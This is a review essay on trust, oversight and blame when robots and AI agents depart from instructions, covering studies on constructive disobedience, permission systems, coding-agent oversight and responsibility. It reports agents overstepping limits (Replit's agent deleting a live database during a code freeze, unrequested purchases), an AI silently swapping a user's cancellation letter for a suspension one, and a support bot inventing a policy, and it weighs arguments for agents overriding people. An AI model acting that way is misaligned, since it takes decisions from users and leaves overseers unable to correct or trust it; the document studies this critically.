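In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues' *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), a human or robot partner led participants through another simulated mission, where they ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only trust in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

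The explanation about the riverbed relied on a fact, and everyone on the mission wanted the faster route if it was safe. Explaining a risky choice, by contrast, reveals a priority that the other person may not share. Someone can accept that an agent is competent and still object to how it weighs their safety against speed, and a clearer explanation may only make the disagreement more obvious.

### Refusing an order that defeats its own purpose

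An agent can also depart from instructions by declining to act. *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) uses "constructive disobedience" for cases in which an agent breaks a command to follow a higher rule or serve what the person really wants. Briggs and Wasylyshyn were interested in cases where the person would not have given the command had he or she known what the agent knew.

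Volunteers from two US Navy research centres read about two warehouse robots, and the analysis covered the 55 who passed most of the attention checks. Both robots carried out an ordinary command in the same way. A worker then told each to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other said it could not because that would violate safety regulations, and left the pallet where it was.

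On every overall measure, the volunteers put more trust in the robot that correctly refused than in the obedient one. Their willingness to rely on it averaged 4.38 out of 7, compared with 2.86 for the obedient robot. But they were equally keen to have a good way to monitor each robot.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn also report that people found the disobedient robot less predictable, but the evidence is weak. The average difference was 0.76 points on an 11-step scale, and individual answers varied so much (a standard deviation of 3.94) that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

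The robot that refused also gave a reason, while the obedient robot said only one word. Some of the largest differences in the ratings were on whether the robot "provides appropriate information" and "provides feedback". Part of the extra trust may come from the explanation rather than the disobedience. Testing an obedient robot that warned about the exit before blocking it, or a robot that refused without giving a reason, would have separated the two effects.

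The volunteers also had a big advantage over the people on the military mission. The story told them that the spot was in front of an emergency exit, so they could see that the refusal was right. The experiment did not test robots that refuse harmless commands or overlook real hazards, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that such errors could make people trust a disobedient robot less than one that always obeys.

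### Acting without approval, then offering to give up authority

The warehouse robot left the final decision to the worker, who could still have moved the pallet. In Kroon's *Put Words into Action* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, a robot made a decision that was a human's to make.

Thirty people each led a simulated rescue team with two robots. RescueBot searched for victims mostly on its own, while HelperBot followed instructions. The team had agreed that the human controlled HelperBot, so RescueBot had to ask before using it. About four minutes in, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to help it without asking the human. The order helped the rescue, since HelperBot was needed to clear an obstacle or carry a victim, but it took away the human's choice.

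RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also gave up some authority, recommending actions where it had previously announced them, and offered a button that would stop it from using HelperBot. These are the average trust scores:

| RescueBot's response | Before it acted without approval | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
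| Promise and less authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Neither response restored trust. The difference between them was not significant, though with 15 people in each group, only a large difference would have been. Kroon suggests the button may have kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done, and it also gave them one more thing to manage.

The fall in trust may have had little to do with the unapproved order. No group worked with a RescueBot that always asked for approval, so nobody knows how far trust would have fallen anyway. The simulation also became much slower as it ran, and several participants complained about slow robots or poor communication.

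How people used the button shows more directly how much discretion they were willing to grant. Of the 15 people who had the button, nine used it at least once to bar RescueBot from using HelperBot. Five of those nine had lifted the ban by the end, even though average trust in their group was falling. They may have had little choice, because some victims needed two rescuers to carry them, and a human who kept the robots apart had to help carry those victims.

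Some participants did not mind the loss of control. One wrote that people don't need full control over the robots if the robots keep them informed. Another, from the group that received only a promise, wrote that the robots had "acted and performed 100% on my decisions", which was not true. Neither objected to RescueBot's departure from the plan, but the second person may never have noticed it.

### Must a good teammate sometimes disobey?

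In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that a good teammate must sometimes refuse an order. By that standard, RescueBot's behaviour is not necessarily a fault. Mirsky's model is the guide dog, which trainers teach to stay put if its handler orders it to cross a road when a car is coming. Mirsky calls this intelligent disobedience. The term means much the same as constructive disobedience, but Mirsky extends it to agents that take over from people or break the limits set for them.

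Mirsky argues that AI agents sometimes judge a situation better than the people instructing them, and that if they obey anyway, the team loses the benefit of that judgment or someone gets hurt. Mirsky also holds that an agent can recognise when an order conflicts with the person's real goals, and concludes that designers should let it disobey in such cases, within limits.

It is hard to deny that agents sometimes know better. But an agent also has to know when it does, and how sure it needs to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose a departure gains an amount G if the agent is right and loses an amount L if it is wrong, compared with following the plan. If p is the probability that the agent is right, departing pays on average only when

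p > L / (G + L)

On the military mission, the detour could save two minutes or lose all the supplies. If losing the supplies is nine times as bad as saving two minutes is good, the robot should leave the route only if it is more than 90% sure that it can cross the river. A guide dog, by contrast, should refuse to cross a road even on a fairly weak suspicion that a car is coming, because refusing to cross an empty road wastes a few seconds, while obeying in front of a car could kill its handler.

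The risk that obeying will cause harm also doesn't justify an override by itself, because an agent can often ask first. A dog can't describe the car, but the robot on the mission could have reported the dry riverbed and waited for an answer before it turned. An override is easiest to defend when there is no time to ask. Kox and colleagues suggest that a robot should either request permission before it does something unplanned, or act alone only under conditions that people have agreed in advance.

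To recognise a conflict, an agent has to know what people are trying to achieve. Mirsky describes a model with five steps:

1. The agent holds standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It interprets the handler's immediate request.
3. It infers how the handler plans to carry that request out.
4. It checks the plan against both the request and the standing goals.
5. If they conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command.

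For example, a guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. It could then suggest a different route to the same destination.

Disobedience works best where goals are clear and feedback is quick. Mirsky accepts that it is riskier in surgery, education and mental health, where goals are complicated and mistakes may take a long time to appear. Much office work has the same problem. An agent that lets a four-dollar mismatch through may see the rule against it as pointless only because nobody explained that the company uses the rule to catch a particular kind of fraud.

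Mirsky argues that research should start with agents whose objectives are fully aligned with those of their human teammates, whose freedom to act is clearly bounded, and whose human designers keep ultimate control. The argument relies heavily on full alignment. If an agent has exactly the same objectives as its teammates and often anticipates more than they do, few people would object to its occasional disobedience. Mirsky doesn't settle the difficult question of what disobedience to allow when nobody can be sure that the agent is aligned. Mirsky also points out that people might exploit an agent's ability to disobey by persuading it to override its own safeguards.

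Control by designers is also different from control by the person whose order the agent overrides. Mirsky gives the example of a grammar checker that corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This seems to contradict Mirsky's statement elsewhere that, at this level of autonomy, the user decides whether to make a correction. The lawyer who signs the document is responsible for its wording and may have had a good reason to reject the correction.

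### Why a good explanation is not enough

Mirsky wants agents to be able to explain why they have overridden an instruction. One objection is that a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a bad departure. The riverbed mission partly supports this, since a false explanation kept trust high until people learned the result. Failure then reduced trust as much as it did for the silent robot. The danger is therefore greatest where people never learn the result, or learn it too late to undo anything.

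People may also let a departure stand when the outcome is in front of them. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI replaced the cancellation letter people needed with one that only requested a suspension. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the suspension letter and only seven sent a letter that cancelled. The share who sent a letter of some kind was 87%, almost the same as the 88% in a group whose AI complied, so a company that only counted completed letters would not have detected the problem.

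In three groups, the AI openly resisted or challenged the request but did not replace the letter. This resistance stopped many people from completing the task, and only 47% to 60% of people in these groups sent a letter. The letters they sent did cancel, as they had intended. The number of suspension letters does not show whether people missed the change or saw it and didn't mind.

Mirsky's argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that disobeys by stopping and saying why, as the warehouse robot did. It is much weaker for an agent that does something else and presents the result as if it had followed instructions, because people can respond to an objection only if they know about it.

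### What the word "teammate" might add

Mirsky writes that agents that can disobey have changed from "passive tools" into teammates. These labels might affect how people interpret a departure from the plan. People may assume that a tool is broken when it does something unexpected, but think that a teammate doing the same thing is showing initiative. If so, calling an agent a teammate would increase the discretion that people tolerate.

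People may instead feel more let down by a teammate who ignores an agreement than by a program with a bug. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered a scenario in which an AI rejected a person's instructions and reported to a superior. Twenty of them (71%) called this bad behaviour, and five had mixed views, mostly because they thought the AI was trying to keep people safe. One objected that the AI had gone "beyond what I've engaged [it] to be". A label could help define an AI's role, but it isn't obvious whether "teammate" would make reporting to a superior seem more acceptable or less.

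None of the experiments with the military robot, the warehouse robots, RescueBot or the AI teammate that disobeyed orders and lied compared a "teammate" with a "tool" departing from a plan in the same way. Any claim that the teammate label makes people accept more departures is therefore an inference from other evidence. Kox and colleagues classify the human and robot in their study as peers, and suggest that later studies make the human a supervisor.

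That evidence gives only limited support to the idea that people would be more forgiving. Introducing ALEX-3 as an employee did not significantly increase the authority managers would give it, but managers in companies with AI agents on the org chart missed more of its errors. If they also missed more departures from instructions, more of those departures would go uncorrected because nobody had noticed them, not because managers had become more tolerant.

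An experiment could test whether calling an agent a teammate makes people more lenient about departures or less likely to notice them. Participants would receive identical work from an agent introduced as either a teammate or a tool. Some of the work would depart from their instructions in helpful ways and some in harmful ways, and participants could restore what they had asked for. The researchers would record who opened the changed passage, who could later describe the change and who reversed it. If the teammate label makes people more lenient, those who noticed a departure would reverse it less often when it came from a teammate. If the label makes them less attentive, fewer would notice a teammate's departures.

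## Software agents that do more than they were asked

Most of the robots and agents in those experiments departed from a plan once, in a staged situation. The software agents of 2026 can read email, spend money and delete files, so they have many chances a day to go beyond what someone asked. Many ask permission first. When they do, a person decides whether the uninvited action goes ahead, and whether anyone corrects it later depends on how well that person checks the work.

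### Seven uninvited actions in one day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Eleven of its actions were needed for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

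Three groups supervised the same day of 18 actions, each under a different permission system. The 34 people in the first group allowed or refused every action. For the 44 people in the second group, an AI model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to them. The 35 people in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

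Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the overreach went ahead in the group that wrote its own rules, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action and 46% in the group with the AI reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the rules group and the approval group was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rules group and the AI reviewer group was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

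Yan added 19 people to the group with its own rules after the random assignment ended, which could have biased the comparison. But among the people Yan assigned at random, the gap between that group and the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25 points.

The rules failed mainly because they decided so little. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off each decision until the assistant wanted to act. They then usually said yes. These are the shares of prompts that people approved for each uninvited action:

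| Uninvited action | Approved every action themselves | AI model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
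| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The phone call raises the averages, and many people would welcome it. Without it, approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one harmless action.

The last column leaves out people who weren't asked because their rules already covered the action. For example, ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so the assistant didn't ask them about reading messages. People who saw the prompt were probably more permissive than the group as a whole. This can't explain the whole difference, though, because the 60% figure for overreach that went ahead covers everyone in the group, including people who had ruled it out.

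Haste doesn't explain the higher approval rate well either, because the group that approved the most was not the fastest. People spent about nine seconds on each prompt under their own rules, about eight when asked to approve every action, and about twelve when the AI model had reviewed the actions first. These averages are only a rough guide because the mix of actions differed between the groups. Yan's experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more.

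The AI reviewer picked out every case of overreach, yet people approved nearly half of them, even though they had read that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Overreach in this group went ahead because of human decisions rather than a failure to detect it. Across all three groups, 386 of the 791 uninvited actions went ahead, and people had explicitly approved all but 15 of those 386.

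### Permission before and acceptance afterwards

Yan's experiment measured the discretion people granted by whether they approved prompts. It also measured the discretion they tolerated by asking them to review, at the end of the day, a list of the actions that had gone ahead and mark each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Yan does not report these answers, so the experiment shows how much overreach people allowed but not how much of it they accepted afterwards.

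The missing answers matter because people may have approved the travel insurance for different reasons. Some may have wanted it, in which case the assistant showed useful initiative, while others may have assumed it was part of the booking. If most people had marked the insurance "Fine with it", the high approval rate would suggest that people preferred a proactive assistant, but if many had marked it "Not what I wanted", the prompt would have failed as a safeguard.

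People sometimes approved actions similar to ones they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions such as whether an assistant should read their private messages uninvited to fill in some details. In the group whose members set their own rules, there were 56 cases in which someone had answered "never" to such a question, set the broader rule to "ask", and then received a prompt for the matching action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the group's 35 members did so at least once.

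People who approved actions they had said they would refuse may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have been less careful because the assistant was waiting for an answer. The actions involved no real money or messages, which probably made them easier to approve. Still, a company can't assume that employees will refuse what they say they would.

People in all three groups also reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so no one could have used these reports to tell which system let through the most overreach.

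### Looking careful and finding the defect

A permission prompt at least draws attention to an action. When an agent hands over finished work, the person has to find any departure from the instructions without that help. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people do this with a coding agent, and separated three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
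- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running it on new inputs or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether the check found the defect and led to a fix.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

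One task, for instance, was to add up the charges on each gym member's account. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose the mistake, but entering one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Their success varied enormously from task to task, while their confidence hardly moved:

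| Task | Silent defect fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | 8% | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report the status of equipment | 33% | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 50% | 3.83 |
| Reconcile bills | 75% | 4.50 |

Each figure comes from only 11 or 12 attempts, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the overall pattern is clear. People who had missed the defect were nearly as confident as those who had fixed it, and gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

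In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but often it was too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 attempts they examined a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognised what the evidence meant. The hardest step was working out what might be wrong, and you could not tell from the number of tests someone ran whether they had managed it.

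These numbers also help distinguish leniency from inattention. People left the silent defect in place 43 times but had recognised it in only four of those cases, so they rarely chose to tolerate it.

Thoroughness ratings were more informative than confidence ratings, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their check almost a point higher on the task where they fixed the defect. They could tell which check had been more careful without knowing whether it was careful enough to find the defect.

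Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer the checking took. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits the idea that they stopped to read and think.

Programming skill helped people find defects, but more experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. An agent lets beginners hand in work they could not have written, and they are the least able to tell whether it is right.

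Seeing a failure may have made people more alert for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but the drop resembles the complacency that the inspection robot Panda's good record may have caused. Social loafing is a less likely explanation here because nobody had a partner checking the same work.

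People also fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first three solutions had done, up from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

### How often agents overstep

Experiments that stage overreach can't show how common it is in ordinary use. The figures in two late-2026 classifications of agent failures can't either, because both count complaints or incidents without recording how many tasks went well.

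For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them written by people interested in coding agents or in running AI models themselves. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. The researchers counted 6,623 failures in these posts, since some posts described several.

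Of those 6,623 failures, 498 (7.5%) were scope expansion, in which the agent took on work outside the task. Another 52 (0.8%) were role boundary violations, in which the agent took a role other than the one its user had assigned. In one of these, the user wanted the agent only to advise, but it began rewriting the document. In another 276 failures (4.2%), the agent took a consequential step without asking.

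The 7.5% is therefore a share of reported failures, not of posts or tasks. Scope expansion appears in at most 0.3% of all the posts. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to exceed its instructions on a given job, because people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked. In a test against human judgments, about 95% of the labels the classifier assigned were right, but it missed about a third of the labels it should have assigned.

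Reddit may not show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues also gave 73 experienced users an example of each kind of failure and asked whether they had experienced it. The ranking of failures by how many users had experienced them was unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Users also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will under-represent those failures, though the users were judging written scenarios and were not tested on what they notice.

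One participant's account shows why studies should measure whether people accept a deviation separately from whether they would keep delegating. After an agent overstepped, the participant inspected its changes, discarded them all and made the intended fix by hand. The participant still called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate to an agent again.

The second classification, in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers 695 cases from two public databases of AI failures. In 261 of them (38%), the researchers found a boundary violation, meaning that the agent reached further or did more than the user had asked. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

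This 38% is compatible with the 7.5% from Reddit. The databases collect cases that caused harm or public controversy, one incident can count under several headings, and Wang and colleagues define both agents and boundary violations broadly. For example, they include an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. Most of the boundary violations (170 of 261) came from systems whose users were involved at every step, not from agents working alone.

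In another 88 incidents (13%), people did not know that they were dealing with an AI or in what capacity it was acting. An AI support agent at the software company Cursor answered customers as "Sam" and blamed a login fault on a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as an official statement, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. The name and the support channel may have made the invented policy more believable, but no one compared the response with the same answer from a plainly labelled program.

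### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 a company founder was using a coding agent made by Replit. The founder had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the company's live production database. It then reported that it had done so "without permission". The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

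Unlike Yan's participants, who often didn't refuse when they could, the founder had already refused, but the system did not enforce the refusal. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent through the same channel as every other instruction, and the agent may weigh it against the rest. A permission system outside the agent can block a command regardless of what the agent decides.

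More careful checking afterwards could not have prevented the loss. The founder didn't tolerate the deviation in any useful sense either, because the damage was done before anyone could accept or reverse the deletion. If the way the agent was presented played any part, it would have done so earlier, in the decision to let the agent work where it could reach the live database. The published account doesn't describe how that decision was made.

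### What people say they want to delegate

People who use coding agents at work describe firm limits on what the agents can access. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant an agent read access than other kinds of access. About 62% would never give it access to sensitive data, 59% to email or other personal information, and 56% to administrator rights, which give control of a whole machine. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

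Those answers suggest that practitioners would refuse much of the overreach in Yan's experiment, though Yan's participants were a different group, without software jobs, and only 10 of 35 chose "never" for private information. The practitioners' habits also leave some doubt about how well they stick to their limits. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

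One interviewee said that paying close attention "kind of defeats the point of being faster", because a new request arrives every few seconds. Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may be reasonable, so the figure doesn't necessarily show carelessness. But someone who expects to approve nearly everything has little reason to read closely, and a rare bad request looks much like the others.

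Practitioners do pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain more powerful access, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if the description makes the risk obvious. It helps less when a harmful change looks like routine work, as the silent defects did.

Members of the public also want to delegate more in some areas of life than in others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. For one imagined task in each of nine areas of life, participants said how much they would want an AI agent to do if it could do the whole task. They wanted more automation for communication and travel, and less for mental health, physical health and professional work.

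People who trusted the agent more, or wanted AI to take the lead, also wanted it to do more of the task. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted it to do less. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising someone's trust would make them hand over more.

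Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. People asked for help or collaboration in 66% of the answers that the researchers could classify, and they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself in 48%. An answer could count as both. People explicitly kept the right to review the work or make the final decision in only about 9% of the answers.

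Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work but people stay involved or keep the final say. The preference for collaboration is better evidence that people want to stay involved than the 9% is that they want the final say. But the question was about how the AI should do the task, and many people may have assumed they could overrule it, so an agent could only guess whether those who didn't mention the final say would give it up.

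### The same label for everyone

None of these six studies compared role labels. Yan told all participants that their job was "like supervising a new assistant", whichever permission system they used. Wheeler and colleagues gave everyone the same definition of an AI agent as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and act. The programmers all worked with a "coding agent". These studies therefore can't show whether the word "teammate" would make people approve more overreach or miss more defects.

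They do show how weak checking can be even when AI is not called a teammate. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers' checking was also weak when they reviewed documents from an "AI tool". A company that started calling its "AI teammate" a tool could not assume that its staff would begin to check its work effectively.

Even if people already check a plainly labelled agent weakly, calling it a teammate could still do harm, because the label could raise or lower the number of uninvited actions they approve. Researchers could test this in Yan's simulated day by changing one sentence of the instructions. The approvals would show whether the label changed how much discretion people granted, and the review at the end, if the researchers reported it, would show whether people were still happy with what they had allowed.

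## Who is blamed when a human and an AI err together

Giving a machine a position seems to move blame towards it. The students in the 2004 parts depot blamed a robot more if its title was "supervisor", and managers at companies with AI agents on the org chart held ALEX-3 more accountable than an AI tool. But in a set of experiments from 2026, people who imagined making a mistake alongside an AI took more responsibility than people who imagined making the same mistake alongside a colleague.

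### A lending mistake with no obvious culprit

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues asked people to imagine working in the loans department of "Bank X". In the story, they were "teamed up" with either an AI system or a colleague. The two checked payslips and identity documents together, decided whether to approve each loan, and set the amount. Customers later complained that the bank had based their borrowing limits on their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay, and an internal audit held the team responsible. Participants did not learn which of the two had made the mistake.

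Participants then divided responsibility between themselves and their teammate on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the participant's). Later studies averaged three sliders, on which participants rated whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. In some versions, participants judged another employee instead of themselves.

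These are the average shares that fell on the human being judged:

| Mistake (participants in the study) | Person judged | Human teammate | AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified client information (602, with the next row) | Another employee | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
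| Loans that clients could not repay (296) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| Discriminatory lending (601, with the next row) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
| Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

A summary in the paper lists the largest difference as 14 points, but the averages in the text give 13, which also fits the overall estimate for that study. The seriousness of the mistake had no significant effect. People shifted responsibility towards the human for a filing error that caused another team some overtime, just as they did for falsified records.

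In the first study, people with an AI teammate still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, though less than others put on a human colleague. With a human colleague, most people stayed fairly close to an even split, but with an AI their answers varied much more (for the falsified records, the standard deviation was 22.7 with an AI and 10.8 with a human). Some probably held the human almost entirely responsible, while others mainly blamed the AI.

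Nyilasy and colleagues find it remarkable that people did this against their own interest, since people usually protect themselves when something goes wrong. Participants still protected themselves somewhat. Those with an AI teammate took 56 points of responsibility but assigned 64 to Jo, an employee in the same position. The job was also imaginary, so they had nothing to lose. A real loan officer who might be dismissed could well accept less responsibility.

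The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, and the first alone would be weak evidence (p = .036). But the effect appeared in all four, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the other three results (p < .001 each). The lack of preregistration is a bigger problem for the explanation of the effect than for the evidence that it exists.

### Freedom to decide, or a mind

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to make their own decisions. In their example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, mechanics who had acted under pressure were blamed less than the executives above them. On this view, an AI resembles the mechanics because people assume it works within limits others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision.

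In the study with 602 people, participants answered six questions about which teammate could have had more freedom, for example to plan the work or to decide things without consulting anyone. On a scale where 50 means equal freedom, the human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with another human, a difference of 17.6 points. Each extra point of freedom was associated with about 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying 17.6 by 0.30 gives about 5.3 points, so perceived freedom accounts for a little under half of the study's 12.15-point effect, and the other 6.8 points remain unexplained.

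In the study with 601 people, Nyilasy and colleagues instead tested mind perception as an explanation. Participants rated how well their teammate could tell right from wrong, understand others' feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI about 3.6 out of 7 and the human about 4.8, but these ratings did not significantly predict how they divided responsibility. Another study ruled out the idea that people take responsibility because working with an AI threatens their self-worth, as people who felt more threatened took slightly less.

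Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that autonomy explains the effect and mind perception does not. However, no single study measured both, and the measures differed in a way that favoured autonomy. Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on a slider between the same two teammates, but rated mind for one teammate alone on a different scale. Someone who tends to move every slider towards the human would make autonomy and responsibility look related, but not mind and responsibility. Participants also rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so it is unclear which judgment they formed first, as in the experiments on mind perception and acceptance.

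Other researchers have varied a machine's autonomy and measured the effect on blame. Their results at first seem opposite to those of the bank studies.

### When the machine acts on its own

NC State's press release *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a 2019 study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, in which 164 people read about workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. It reports that people usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, and the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

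The study's abstract, which the release reprints, is more cautious. People blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and a non-autonomous robot almost as little as environmental factors. Autonomy therefore greatly increased the robot's share of the blame, but on average not above the human's.

This is consistent with the bank studies because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human in the same job, while the North Carolina researchers compared an autonomous robot with an operated one. People can blame an autonomous robot more than an operated one and still blame it less than they would a human colleague. Perceived autonomy predicts both results if people see humans as freer than autonomous machines, and autonomous machines as freer than operated ones.

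A human who monitors a robot has a different job from one who operates it, and might deserve less blame for that reason alone. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, avoided this problem by changing only the words for the machine. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents involving either "an autonomous robot" or "a machine". In one, a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant was stabbed in the shoulder by a metal rod that the robot or machine was moving. Each of 145 people read eight of these accounts.

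People blamed the "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more than the "machine" on a seven-point scale, and rated its agency 0.27 points higher. In a second study with 143 people, the differences were 0.35 for blame and 0.30 for agency. People attributed almost no feeling to it under either label, so perceived feeling can't explain the extra blame. This is good evidence that a label alone can change how much people blame a machine, but only slightly. The label also described the machine as autonomous, which the word "teammate" does not.

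In the first study, Dawtry and Callan also asked about a manager who was directly responsible for employees' safety. People blamed that manager about equally under both labels, with a difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). A third study, with 282 people, had a similar result. In its scenario, a military robot shot a civilian girl during a raid. People blamed the robot more if it was described as more sophisticated (3.53 against 2.95 out of 7), but this made no significant difference to how much they blamed the commanding officer or the technician who deployed the robot. In both studies, people blamed the humans far more than the machine.

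So people can blame a machine more without blaming the human less. They could rate each party separately in these studies, whereas the slider in the bank studies gave every point taken from one teammate to the other. The bank studies therefore can't show whether a 10-point shift towards the human means that people blame the human more or the AI less.

### Giving the machine a name

A company may give an agent a name and a personality without mentioning autonomy. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether human details are enough to make people blame an AI. In one experiment, 163 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Some read about an unnamed AI, and others about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*.

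People rated the AI as more at fault when it was given human details (3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 without them), but they did not blame anyone else less. They rated the company's fault at 6.04 with those details and 5.63 without them. This difference could be due to chance, but scapegoating the AI would have lowered the company's rating.

The results changed in another experiment, where people had to divide 100% of the responsibility. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. An unnamed AI received 5.8% of the responsibility, while an AI presented as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist, received 10.2%. The company's share was 29.5% with the unnamed AI and 23.2% with Tony. Both differences are significant only in a one-sided test, so they are weak evidence. The share assigned to the people who managed the AI barely changed, at 31.0% in one version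 and 30.1% in the other.

Tony's description also said that he could "make intentional decisions", so this experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning the guitar from the effect of claiming independence. The Tay experiment is the better test of a persona because Tay's description made no such claim. Even in that experiment, people blamed the AI much less than the humans behind it.

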